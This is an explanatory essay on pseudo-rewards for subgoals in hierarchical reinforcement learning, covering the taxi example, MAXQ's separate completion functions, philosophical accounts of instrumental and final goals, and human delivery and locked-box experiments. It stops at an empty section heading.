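# Pseudo-rewards for reaching subgoals, and whether they make subtasks genuine goals

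## Rewards, value functions and subtasks

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains a program on a long task by dividing it into shorter ones. In a standard example, a simulated taxi on a small grid must drive to a passenger, pick them up, drive to a destination and drop them off. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) splits this task into two main subtasks, getting the passenger and delivering them. The full task gives twenty points for a delivery and subtracts one for every action, with no extra reward for a pickup. But while the program is working on the first subtask, all its choices concern the pickup, and many hierarchical systems give an additional reward, called a pseudo-reward, for reaching a subgoal like this. This raises the question of whether picking up the passenger is a genuine goal of the program or only a step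 towards the reward for delivery.

### Reward and value

The learning program, called the *agent*, acts one step at a time. At each step it is in some *state* (for the taxi, its square and the passenger's location and destination), takes an *action*, and receives a new state and a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, also requires the current state to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

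For Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the subject, the reward signal defines the goal of the problem, and the agent's sole objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. The reward that defines the whole problem is the *task reward*; some papers call it the extrinsic reward. Its total over time is the return. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

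G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, ten points received on the third step count for 8.1. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. γ can be 1 if a task always ends, but it must be smaller if the task goes on forever, or the sum of rewards may be infinite.

The *value function* V gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to a given policy. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

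V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here a is the action that the policy picks in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, R is the reward for the move, and the sum is over all possible next states. The value of a state is thus the expected reward for the next move plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Many learning algorithms use this equation to update their estimates after each move, shifting the value of the previous state slightly toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state.

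Reward and value are easy to confuse, but the question of whether subtasks are genuine goals depends on distinguishing them. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, works through an example on a five-by-five grid, where the agent moves at random and γ is 0.9. Any move from square A earns 10 points and takes the agent to the far edge, where it will probably bump into the wall and lose a point. Any move from B, two squares along from A, earns 5. The value of A is 8.8, less than the 10 points earned there, because the square where the agent lands has a value of −1.3, and 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) ≈ 8.8. The agent never earns points in the square between A and B, and loses one when it bumps into the wall there. That square's value is still 4.4, the third highest on the grid, and all of it comes from the neighbouring squares.

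Reaching the green in golf is closer to a subgoal. Suppose each stroke gives a reward of −1 and there are no other rewards. For a player who uses only a putter, a ball on the green, one putt from the hole, has a value of −1, while a ball on the tee has a value of −6. Reaching the green earns no extra reward, but it is still very good for the player, and the value function measures exactly how good. The same is true of picking up the passenger in the taxi example.

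Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since a value is a prediction of future rewards. But an agent that chooses by its value estimates will head for states of high value, whether or not those states give rewards themselves. So a taxi program with accurate values will fetch the passenger even if it gets no reward for the pickup. An extra reward for the pickup is unnecessary when values are accurate, and the usual argument for adding one is that accurate values are hard to obtain.

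### Why long tasks are hard to learn

Researchers call a reward sparse when the agent gets little or no feedback until it has completed the task. The immediate trouble is finding the reward at all. In one starting position that Dietterich works through, the best delivery takes ten actions, with six actions to choose from each time. A program that picks at random will hit on a given sequence of ten about once in sixty million attempts. The first two of the ten, which put the passenger in the taxi, come up once in thirty-six. (Wandering routes also end in deliveries, so the true odds are better than that, but fetching remains far easier to stumble on than delivering.)

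After a lucky delivery, the program still has to work out which of its actions led to it. In methods without a hierarchy, information about a future reward has to pass back along the whole path from the goal to the start, so longer paths take longer to learn. With the one-step recipe above, a delivery at first raises only the value of the state just before it. The value of the state before that one rises on a later visit, and so on back to the start.

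Intermediate goals can help a great deal with the first of these problems. *DISCOVER* (2025) compared a method that picks its own intermediate goals with methods that explore using programmed curiosity or modified rewards. None of the other methods reached the target task within the allotted episodes, even in the simpler environments, where the goal-picking method learned the task fairly quickly.

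*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes a series of environments in which exploration became harder even as rewards became more frequent. Whether rewards came at the transitions between subtasks mattered more than how often they came. The subgoal-based methods in the study failed to take advantage of subgoals that brought no prompt reward. This is a fairly direct argument for rewarding the agent when it reaches a subgoal.

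### Subtasks, options and pseudo-rewards

A *subgoal* is a state or condition that the agent should reach on the way to finishing the whole task. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn with limited help from a language model, calls subgoals intermediate objectives. A *subtask* is the part of the task that ends at a subgoal. In Dietterich's definition, a subtask has three parts: a condition for ending it, a set of actions the agent may use (which can include smaller subtasks), and a *pseudo-reward* function, which assigns a number to each way the subtask can end. The pseudo-reward is separate from the task reward. A designer adds it or, in some systems, the agent generates it.

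Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define an *option* as a way of behaving together with a way of stopping, which the agent can select as if it were a single action. Many definitions add a rule for where the option may start. Options can reduce a journey of several hundred steps to a handful of decisions. An option doesn't need a subgoal, so "drive north for ten steps" is a valid option. But many designers give each option its own objective, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure*. In their example of a robot learning to grasp, the grasping option receives a positive signal when the robot holds the object, and it stops at that point. A higher-level policy learns separately when grasping is useful for the task. Klissarov and colleagues call the signal an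 option reward and list "pseudo-reward" and "subgoal reward" as other names for it.

One reason to give a subtask its own reward signal is that the task reward may be zero throughout the subtask. Suppose that a maze gives a reward of one at the exit and zero everywhere else, and that the subtask is to reach a doorway halfway through. If the learner adds up only the task reward between the start and the doorway, every policy scores zero, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them.

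A separate problem is that some ways of ending a subtask are better than others. Dietterich describes a robot that must leave a room with two doors and reach a goal in the next room, losing one point per move. After leaving the first room, it loses two more points if it used one door and six if it used the other. A learner that counts only the moves made inside the first room will take whichever door is nearer, because its sum leaves out the points lost afterwards. It also needs to know how good each ending is, and the pseudo-reward can supply that information.

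The taxi is an easier case. The agent loses a point for every action, and the subtask of getting the passenger ends only with a pickup, so the task reward alone favours a quick pickup. Designers can also build an option without any reward, for instance by having the agent copy demonstrations or by writing the behaviour as code. Some subtasks do need a separate reward signal, but this depends on the task and on how the agent is to learn.

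### Four places to count a subgoal reward

A designer who rewards a subgoal must also decide which sums of rewards will include that reward. Systems that look alike from the outside differ a good deal in this choice.

In MAXQ, Dietterich's method, the pseudo-reward is used only within the subtask. The program adds it to the task reward while looking for the best way to carry out the subtask, but uses a second set of values, without the pseudo-reward, to calculate what the subtask is worth to its parent task. Dietterich keeps the two sets separate because a pseudo-reward mixed into all the values would "contaminate" them and in effect change the problem. If a designer gave the taxi's fetching subtask a hundred points for a pickup, the top level would still value the fetch by the number of moves it took.

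A pseudo-reward can also be added to the task reward in a subtask that accounts for what happens after it ends. In the design of Sutton and colleagues, the agent receives the ordinary task reward at every step of the subtask. When the subtask stops, the agent receives an estimate of the task reward still to come from that state, plus a bonus if the state has some chosen feature. MAXQ subtasks also add pseudo-reward to task reward, but the value they assign for stopping is normally a number the programmer picked, while in Sutton and colleagues' design it is largely the agent's own forecast of the task reward. Sutton and colleagues contrast their subtasks with the common kind that seeks only the shortest path to a subgoal. In their example, a patch of penalties lies between the start and a hallway, and the shortest-path subtask leads the agent straight through the patch while theirs leads it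 around.

A third possibility is to make the subgoal reward the only reward a module gets. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built h-DQN, an agent with two learning modules. The upper module learns to choose goals that maximise the task reward. The lower module chooses the actions and is rewarded only for reaching the chosen goal, so points won or lost in the game along the way do not count towards its total reward.

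Finally, the designer can add the subgoal reward to the whole agent's reward instead of accounting for it separately. This is the simplest option, and there is evidence that it can speed up learning. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai and Baek, 2021) reports that subgoal rewards reduced the rounds of computation an agent needs before it can reach a goal, in problems where it can pass each subgoal only once per attempt. When several routes led to the goal, however, an agent with subgoal rewards might miss the shortest one. An agent rewarded only at the end found the shortest route but needed much more computation.

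Whether subgoal rewards speed up learning depends on their sizes. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) tested them on a chain of sixty states with nineteen subgoals. Giving the same reward at every subgoal led to slower learning than a well-chosen reward function without subgoals. Unequal subgoal rewards, computed by linear programming, led to significantly faster learning than equal ones.

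*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises against rewarding an agent for reaching subgoals. In its example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, not for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game. This advice concerns the whole agent's reward, and does not obviously apply to a pseudo-reward used only within a subtask.

### A goal or a device

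One answer to the question about the taxi is that fetching the passenger is a genuine goal. The same textbook chapter proposes the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of some reward signal. A subtask with its own pseudo-reward, policy and value function seems to fit that description as well as the whole program does. Sutton and Barto also apply the word "agent" to parts of machines, such as one that only monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the rest of the robot. If a battery monitor can be an agent with a goal, it is hard to see why the lower module of h-DQN could not be one too, with whatever goal the upper module had chosen.

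The other answer is that fetching is a means of getting the task reward. The designer added the pseudo-reward to help the program learn to deliver passengers, and calling the fetching subtask is useful to the top level only because deliveries are rewarded. On this view the pseudo-reward is more like a value than a reward, because it stands in for a forecast of later rewards that the program cannot yet make. Fetching would then be what philosophers call an instrumental goal, one pursued for what it leads to, rather than a final goal.

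In ordinary speech, something can be both a goal and a means to another goal. Sutton and Barto describe a man making breakfast. Each of his movements has a goal, such as grasping a spoon, which serves another goal, and all of them ultimately serve getting nourishment. Whether we treat fetching a passenger as a genuine goal or only as a means, we predict the same behaviour from a taxi that fetches and delivers without trouble. The predictions can differ when fetching a passenger costs more than the fare will bring in.

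## Tests for whether a subtask is a goal

A taxi program might fetch a passenger even when doing so lowers its total task reward. Whether fetching is then one of its goals depends on what a goal is. Philosophers have mostly asked what people value things for, while some reinforcement learning researchers define a goal by how it ranks possible behaviours.

### Ends, means and conditions

A final goal, which writers on AI often call a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An entry on the forum LessWrong gives getting into a car as an example of an instrumental goal, since we do it to drive somewhere. Eating chocolate for pleasure is a final goal, because the preference does not depend on any later consequence.

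The entry also warns that the sum of the instrumental values of events is meaningless, since it may count some value twice. In the taxi task, adding the value of a pickup to the reward for the delivery would count the same fare twice. Including a pseudo-reward for the pickup in the total for the whole task risks the same double counting.

These definitions make every goal sound either final or instrumental. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness* (first published in 1983), argues that people often confuse two distinctions: one between ends and means, and one between things that have value in themselves and things that get it from another source. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, explains that the first is about how we value things and the second is about how things come to have value. Someone can therefore value a thing as an end even though its value depends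 on something else.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, quotes Korsgaard's best-known example, a mink coat. Nobody would care about coats if people did not get cold. But people who want a mink coat would not swap it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one, and might list it with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, quotes another passage, in which Korsgaard concludes that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, reads Aristotle as holding a similar view of amusement, on which people need to relax because they cannot work continuously and, given that amusement has this use, can also choose it as an end.

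Tucker objects that the coat cannot have final value. If it is valuable for its own sake because it is useful, and useful because warmth is valuable, then its value comes from the value of something else. But this argument is about what value the coat has and whether it deserves to be cared about for its own sake, not about how its owner treats it. Langton's miser, for example, values money for its own sake although money is only instrumentally valuable. With a taxi program, we are likewise asking only how the program treats the pickup.

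Fetching could be a conditional end of this kind. While the program is learning the subtask, its aim is the pickup, but the designer set that aim only because pickups lead to deliveries. Someone who values a frying pan on the condition that it is useful can presumably notice when it stops being useful. In a taxi program, the condition may exist only in the designer's reasons for writing the pseudo-reward, in which case nothing in the program will respond if pickups stop leading to deliveries.

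### Goals as rankings of policies

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, start from two properties of goals. First, goals control rational behaviour, whereas a desire may not affect behaviour at all and a habit may affect it in ways that are not rational. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon will train, eat well and turn up on the day. Second, goals combine with other goals and with knowledge. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps will start to stretch. Abel and Ho do not mean these as necessary and sufficient conditions, so a subtask that lacked one might still count as a goal.

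They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. A reward is notation, like a word, and it stands for a preference over policies, which is a ranking of ways of behaving from better to worse. Deriving this ranking from the rewards requires a rule for combining them, usually the expected discounted sum. Two reward functions therefore express the same goal if they rank all policies alike, even if their numbers differ.

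Doubling all the rewards in the taxi task, for instance, gives 40 points for a delivery and −2 for each action, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding 2 to every reward, however, changes the goal, because each action then earns a point instead of losing one. With no discounting, the program does best by driving around forever and never delivering anyone.

The same check works on pseudo-rewards. Suppose the fetching subtask can end only with a pickup, and the designer adds a pseudo-reward of 100 points for the pickup to the usual −1 per action. A route of six actions now scores 94 instead of −6, and a route of nine scores 91 instead of −9. Every route that reaches the passenger gains the same 100 points, so their ranking stays the same, and the pseudo-reward has not given the subtask a new goal.

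In Dietterich's room with two doors, pseudo-rewards change the ranking of the exits. Suppose the nearer door is two moves away and leads to a loss of six points later, while the farther door is four moves away and leads to a loss of two. Counting only moves inside the room, the nearer door scores −2 and the farther door −4, so the nearer door is better. With pseudo-rewards of −6 and −2 for the two exits, the totals become −8 and −6, and the farther door is better. The subtask now has a different goal, which fits the whole task better than the old one did. So a separate reward signal does not always create a separate goal, and when it does, that goal does not always conflict with the task.

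Abel and Ho treat potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that leaves the best policies unchanged, as another case of two notations with one meaning. Here, though, they refer only to the best behaviour, not the whole ranking of behaviours. That is a weaker requirement, because two rewards might rank the same route first but different routes second, which would matter if the first route were closed.

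One statement of a goal may be easier to use than another that means the same thing. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. Roughly the same behaviour satisfies both, but it is easier to start planning from a single dish to cook than from all the restaurants one might avoid. Some subgoals may likewise restate part of a larger goal in a form that a program can learn from sooner, as "get the passenger into the taxi" could for "deliver the passenger".

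A hierarchical program builds a long behaviour by joining shorter ones that it learned for separate goals, so it can carry out every subtask perfectly and still do the whole task badly. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has one route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route.

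### Four tests

Together, the two accounts suggest four tests for whether a subtask is a goal, though neither gives a yes-or-no criterion. A test can give different results for the module that carries out the subtask and for the whole agent.

The easiest test to apply is whether the subtask has its own standard of success, so that it can go well or badly whatever happens in the rest of the task. Fetching has one. If the taxi reaches the passenger by the shortest route and then breaks down, the fetch was still good. The option "drive north for ten steps" has a rule for stopping but no standard of success, since there is no better or worse way to do it. For the whole agent, a good fetch followed by a breakdown just loses points. The test is weak because nearly any subtask with a pseudo-reward passes it at the module level, including one whose pseudo-reward only rewards behaviour the task already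 favours.

Conflict between the subgoal and the task is more revealing. Suppose a passenger is so far away that the whole trip takes 25 actions and loses 5 points overall, even with the 20 points for delivery. Suppose also that the top level of the program can end the shift instead, without losing any points. A fetching module with a pseudo-reward for pickups will set off whenever the top level calls it, but a top level with accurate values of the task reward will not call it. The agent as a whole therefore follows the task, even though the module's behaviour follows the subgoal.

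If the program makes the trip anyway because points for the pickup have entered the top level's total, then fetching competes with the task reward in the agent as a whole. The trip must lower the task reward, because a trip that makes no difference to it is much weaker evidence of a preference for the subgoal. A program may also make a losing trip because its estimates are wrong, so the evidence is stronger if it keeps making such trips after plenty of experience with the losses.

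A subgoal can also stop serving the task partway through, as when the passenger cancels while the taxi is on its way. It then matters whether the pursuit stops and what stops it. The top level might register the cancellation and interrupt the subtask at once. The taxi might instead keep driving to the empty kerb, with the program calling the subtask less often only after many such trips had lowered its estimates. Or the fetching might continue until a programmer removed the pseudo-reward. Only the immediate interruption shows that the running program treats fetching as a means to delivery. In the second case, the link between fetching and delivery works through training, and in the third it works through the programmer. The fetching module by itself would not stop in any of these cases unless its own ending condition or reward took account of cancellations.

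The remaining test is who can set, suspend or revise the subgoal. In h-DQN, the upper module chooses a goal and the lower module cannot reject it. In the taxi program, the programmer fixes the pickup as a subgoal in advance, and the top level decides only when to call the subtask. A person going to collect a parcel has more control, and can postpone the errand, drop it or decide that a different parcel will do.

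Control over a subgoal is a poor test of whether a module has a goal of its own, because the whole agent would fail the same test. The designer sets the task reward, and the agent cannot revise it. Lack of control makes a subgoal more like a final goal for the module, because nothing that happens to deliveries can give the module a reason to stop fetching. For the whole agent, the subgoal looks like a means, because the upper module can replace it whenever something else would earn more task reward.

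### Devaluation: taking away the point of an action

Psychologists use a version of the cancellation case to study animals. In reward devaluation, an experimenter trains an animal to act for some outcome, makes that outcome unrewarding, and watches whether the animal still acts. Abel and Ho, citing a 1985 paper by Dickinson, give the example of a rat that has learned to find water in a maze, after which the experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old location with minimal retraining, researchers take this as evidence that it had a goal. Otherwise the behaviour may just be a habit.

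The amount of training matters because habits can fade too. After enough visits without water, a rat would probably stop going to the old location even if it had never gone there for the water. A rat that stops almost at once seems to have combined its knowledge that the route leads to that spot with its knowledge that the water is no longer there. The runner uses the same ability in taking up stretching.

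A program that only stores values and adjusts them after each move is more like the slow rat. If someone cut the reward for a delivery from 20 points to zero, the stored value of a pickup would stay high until new experience lowered it. A program that also stores a model of where its actions lead could recalculate that value before it drove anywhere. Both programs might end up with the same policy, but they would respond very differently on the first trip after the change.

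To apply devaluation to a subtask, an experimenter would remove the value of the task's outcome and see whether the agent still pursued the subgoal. If the taxi stops fetching passengers when deliveries no longer earn reward, it was fetching them to deliver them. If it keeps fetching them, the pickup may have become an end in itself, or fetching may be a habit that no longer serves a goal. Blocking the usual route could distinguish the two. A taxi that finds another way to the passenger is still directing its behaviour towards the pickup, while one that keeps driving into the barrier is repeating a routine.

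Animals sometimes pursue what was originally only a sign of reward. *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making* (Mas-Herrero, Sescousse and colleagues, 2019) describes research on *sign-tracking*, in which a signal that has come to predict food attracts an animal even when the signal is far from the food or in the opposite direction. Some animals engage almost exclusively with the signal, while others use it to work out where the food will be.

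### The delivery experiments

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked for something like a pseudo-reward in people. In their video game, based on Dietterich's taxi task, players used a joystick to steer a truck to a package and then to a house. Delivering the package was the goal, and picking it up was an obvious subgoal.

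The study relied on *prediction errors*, the differences between the value that a learner expected and the value that it now has reason to expect. An ordinary learner has prediction errors only about the task reward. A hierarchical learner should have a second set, about progress towards the current subgoal. To separate the two, the experimenters sometimes made the package jump to a new place before the truck reached it. They chose the new place so that

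distance from truck to package + distance from package to house

stayed the same. All the points that satisfy this condition lie on an ellipse, with the truck and the house as its foci. A jump along the ellipse can bring the package much closer to the truck or take it much farther away without making the whole trip any longer or shorter.

The study's simulations show that a hierarchical learner should register a loss when the package jumps farther away, even if the total distance to the house stays the same, and that an ordinary learner should not. At the moment of one simulated jump, the package was about 8.5 moves away, and the house was about 17 moves away by way of the package. With a discount factor of 0.9, a pseudo-reward of one for reaching the package was worth about 0.41 at that point, and a reward of one for reaching the house was worth about 0.17. A jump that put the package 14.5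 moves away cut the value of the pseudo-reward to about 0.22 and left the value of the house reward unchanged.

Nine people played the game while experimenters recorded electrical activity from their scalps. In a third of the deliveries the package jumped farther from the truck, and in another third it jumped to a new spot at the same distance. The farther jumps produced a more negative voltage over the top of the head, similar to the usual response to a bad outcome but later. In a brain-scanning experiment with 30 other people, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the size of the predicted loss, even after the analysis accounted for how far the package had moved on the screen. A smaller scanning experiment, with 14 people, used jumps that brought the package closer. Activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens, a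 region that often responds to unexpectedly good outcomes, but not in the left.

These results suggest that the players' brains kept track of the package separately. But the players may have just liked reaching packages, and an ordinary learner with a reward for the package would then explain the responses equally well. To check, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues had 22 people choose between two packages before setting off. The length of the whole trip strongly affected their choices, but the distance to the package had no detectable effect, even when the two trips' lengths were within about 20 per cent of each other. A model with no reward for reaching the package also explained the choices better than a model with one.

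By the four tests, the package seems to have had its own standard of success, but people's choices followed the task. We would expect this if picking up the package counted as a success only within the subtask. The choice result is limited, however. With 22 people, a small preference for nearer packages could have gone unnoticed. The players could also see all the distances on the screen, so they did not have to learn from experience which package was better.

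A later study complicates the brain results. Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, in *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned 30 people while the package, now an envelope, sometimes jumped closer to the truck. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the wider area around the region found in 2011, went up. It had also gone up when the package jumped farther away, and a reward signal ought to move in opposite directions for good and bad news. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects how surprising a jump is, and that it may control how much people learn from the event instead of rewarding them. The nucleus accumbens showed no response to the closer jumps. The most reward-like finding of 2011, which came from only 14 people, therefore did not recur in a group twice the size. (The later study describes the 2011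 experiments as having tested only bad news, and does not mention the group of 14.)

The total distance is the same everywhere on the ellipse, so an envelope that moves closer to the truck also moves farther from the house. The brain might therefore be tracking the second leg of the trip rather than the first.

In a second experiment, with 40 people, each jump changed both the distance to the envelope and the length of the whole trip. The researchers expected the medial prefrontal cortex to respond to both changes, but it responded only to the change in the whole trip. They suggest that people may attend to the subgoal only when nothing is happening to the goal. They also say the experiment may have lacked the power to detect a separate response to the subgoal, partly because the two changes were moderately correlated. They contrast their result with a 2013 study by Diuk and colleagues, which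 presented the information about each level as a separate stimulus and found that another region, the ventral striatum, responded at both levels at once.

The clearest contrary evidence about choices comes from Mas-Herrero and colleagues. Twenty people chose repeatedly between two keys, each for a different kind of locked box. The first key opened its box 70 per cent of the time, and an opened box held money 30 per cent of the time. For the second key, the percentages were reversed. Both keys therefore paid out on 21 per cent of tries (0.7 × 0.3), but people reached the subgoal of opening a box more often with the first. When free to choose, they picked the first key 58 per cent of the time. Eight of the 20 significantly preferred it, and none significantly preferred the second.

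Another 19 people also came to prefer the key that more often opened its box when the experimenters replaced the keys and locks with arbitrary symbols, so the preference does not seem to come from a lifetime of finding useful things behind locks. Unequal practice does not explain it either, because two-thirds of the trials forced people to use a particular key, and each key was forced equally often. Impatience to know the result would have favoured the other key, which more often left its box locked and so revealed the result early.

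The two choice experiments may be compatible. Players in the delivery game could compare the trips by looking at the screen, but people with the keys had to learn the odds from their results. Opening a box may then have counted in a key's favour whether or not there was money inside. The preference grew from 54 per cent in the first half of the experiment to 62 per cent in the second, whereas we might expect a beginner's error to shrink with practice.

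This looks like a subgoal influencing a whole person's choices and not only the learning of a subtask. But as Mas-Herrero and colleagues point out, the preference did not reduce people's winnings, so the experiment did not test whether they would pursue the subgoal when it conflicted with the task. A small change to the odds would test this. If the boxes that opened more often held money only 25 per cent of the time, their key would yield money on 17.5 per cent of tries, compared with 21 per cent for the other key. Anyone who still preferred the key that opened more boxes after long practice would be giving up money to open them.

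## MAXQ: a pseudo-reward that the parent task never sees

In the locked-box experiment, people came to prefer the key that opened more boxes, as if opening each box were rewarding in itself. Dietterich designed MAXQ so that this kind of reward would not affect the choice between subtasks.

### The value of a taxi ride

A MAXQ hierarchy for the taxi has four main subtasks. Root is the whole job. Get ends when the passenger is in the taxi, Put ends when the passenger is at the destination, and Navigate ends when the taxi reaches a given target square. Each subtask can use only certain actions and other subtasks. Root can call Get and Put. Get can call Navigate and use the Pickup action, Put can call Navigate and use the Putdown action, and Navigate can use only the four moves. Dietterich treats each single action as a subtask that ends after one step and has a pseudo-reward of zero. The programmer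 has to supply this structure, since MAXQ learns how to carry out subtasks but not which subtasks to have.

Dietterich usually gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to any ending that reached the subgoal and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to every other ending. Strictly speaking, a MAXQ program is therefore usually penalized for stopping elsewhere rather than rewarded for reaching the subgoal.

MAXQ stores values in pieces. When the program is working on subtask i in state s, the value of taking action a is

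Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward while a is running. C(i, s, a), the *completion function*, is the expected reward for finishing i after a has ended, discounted for the time that a takes. If a is a subtask, its V is the Q value of whichever action its own policy picks. The program can therefore split V(a, s) in the same way, and keep splitting until it reaches a single move.

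In the state that Dietterich works through, the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the passenger's destination is seven moves farther on. There is no discounting. The value of the state has four pieces:

| Piece | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V(North, s) | the move to the passenger's square | −1 |
| C(Navigate, s, North) | the rest of the drive to the passenger | 0 |
| C(Get, s, Navigate) | the pickup | −1 |
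| C(Root, s, Get) | seven moves, the putdown and the 20 points for delivery | 12 |

The total is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10. Counting directly gives the same answer, because the ride takes ten actions and the delivery earns 20 points. Dietterich proves that sums like this one can give the exact value of any policy that fits the hierarchy.

The sum contains no pseudo-reward. The first three pieces add up to −2, which is the value of Get by itself, because Get takes two actions and each loses one point. The only reason for Root to call Get is the 12 points expected afterwards. In Root's calculation, fetching the passenger only loses points, and the program stores that loss separately from the points expected to follow.

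### What happens if the program just adds the pseudo-reward

Dietterich begins with a simpler learning algorithm, MAXQ-0, for hierarchies in which every pseudo-reward is zero. To carry out a subtask i from state s, the program picks an action a and runs it to its end. If a is a single action, the program shifts V(a, s) slightly towards the reward it has just received. If a is a subtask, the program first goes through this whole procedure for a. Either way, it then notes the new state s′ and the number of steps N that a took, and updates the completion function of i:

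C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ V(i, s′)

The learning rate α is a small number that sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The program doesn't store V(i, s′) for subtasks, but computes it when needed by searching down the hierarchy for the actions with the highest total of V and C. All the levels can learn at the same time, so Root can start learning before Navigate has finished.

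Simply adding a pseudo-reward to the right-hand side of this update whenever the subtask ends would also raise the parent's value, because the parent uses the child subtask's value as its reward for calling it. Suppose the programmer gives Get 100 points for a pickup. C(Get, s, Navigate) would rise from −1 to 99, the value of Get from −2 to 98, and the value of the whole ride from 10 to 110. Dietterich set out to avoid this contamination.

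An extra 100 points per ride does harm when Root can do something other than fetch and deliver. Suppose Root can either end the shift for 0 points or serve the distant passenger from the earlier example, whose ride takes 25 actions and loses 5 points overall. Root should end the shift, but if its values include the extra 100 points, the ride is valued at 95 and Root chooses it. If Root could only fetch and deliver, the extra points would do no harm, because every ride would gain the same amount.

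### Two completion functions

The full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, keeps two completion functions for every subtask. The inner one, which Dietterich writes with a tilde as C̃, includes the subtask's pseudo-reward R̃, and the program uses it to choose actions within the subtask. The outer one, C, leaves the pseudo-reward out, and the program uses it to calculate what the subtask is worth to its parent. Learning goes as follows:

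1. While working on subtask i in state s, the program picks an action a, runs it to its end, and notes the new state s′ and the number of steps N.
2. It finds a\*, the best next action in s′ according to the inner values. This is the action with the highest total of C̃(i, s′, a\*) and V(a\*, s′).
3. It updates the inner function: C̃(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C̃(i, s, a) + α γᴺ [R̃(s′) + C̃(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′)].
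4. It updates the outer function with the same action a\*, but without the pseudo-reward: C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ [C(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′)].

R̃(s′) is zero unless s′ ends the subtask. If s′ does end it, nothing remains to complete, and the terms with a\* drop out. (In Dietterich's pseudocode, the last term of the inner update is V(a\*, s) instead of V(a\*, s′). This looks like a misprint, because a\* is the best action in s′ and the outer update has s′.)

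The outer update uses a\* even when another action has a higher outer value. The outer function is meant to predict how much task reward the subtask will bring in, and the subtask chooses its actions by the inner values. If the update used the action with the highest outer value instead, Root would get an estimate based on actions the subtask would not take.

The V in both updates is the clean value, which excludes any pseudo-reward. A child's pseudo-reward therefore stays out of both its parent's inner function and its outer one, and each pseudo-reward directly enters the values of only one subtask. In *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, Jonsson and Gómez (2016) explain that one estimate defines the subtask's policy and the parent receives the other as a reward.

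The pseudo-reward can still change the parent's values, but only by changing what the subtask does. For example, suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a storeroom and deliver it, losing a point for every move. The fetching subtask ends when the robot picks up the parcel, which is six moves away, or goes out of the door, which is two moves away. Once it has the parcel, it can expect 15 more points from the delivery. If it leaves without the parcel, the job is over and it earns nothing more.

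With no pseudo-reward, leaving is worth −2 in the subtask and fetching the parcel is worth −6, so the robot leaves. The whole job is then worth −2. If the programmer sets a pseudo-reward of −100 for leaving without the parcel, the inner values become −102 for leaving and −6 for fetching the parcel, so the robot fetches it. In the parent task, fetching is worth −6 and the delivery adds 15 points, so the whole job is worth 9.

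The value of the job has gone up by 11 points, all of them task reward, and the −100 appears in none of the parent's sums. In this room, any penalty above 4 would give the same result. A penalty of 3 would have no effect, because leaving would still be better than fetching, at −5 against −6.

The size of the penalty matters more when the robot cannot be sure how the subtask will end. Suppose that the short route to the parcel passes a busy doorway, where one time in ten somebody pushes the robot out of the room after two moves. A longer route of twelve moves avoids the doorway. The values of the two routes are then:

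| Route | Inner value, penalty 100 | Inner value, penalty 15 | Outer value | Value of whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −15.6 | −7.1 | −5.6 | 7.9 |
| Long | −12 | −12 | −12 | 3 |

With a penalty of 100, the robot takes the long route and the job loses 4.9 points of task reward. With a penalty of 15, it takes the short route, which is better for the job. That penalty is exactly the task reward lost when the robot leaves without the parcel. If the robot controls how the subtask ends, a penalty meant only to rule out bad endings can be as large as the programmer likes. When chance also affects the ending, an oversized penalty makes the robot too cautious, and the best penalty is an accurate forecast of the task reward at stake.

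The outer value of the short route is −5.6, slightly better than the −6 for a fetch that always succeeds, because failed fetches are shorter. The failures still count in the parent's own completion function, where they reduce the 15 points for the delivery to 13.5.

### Best for the subtask and best for the task

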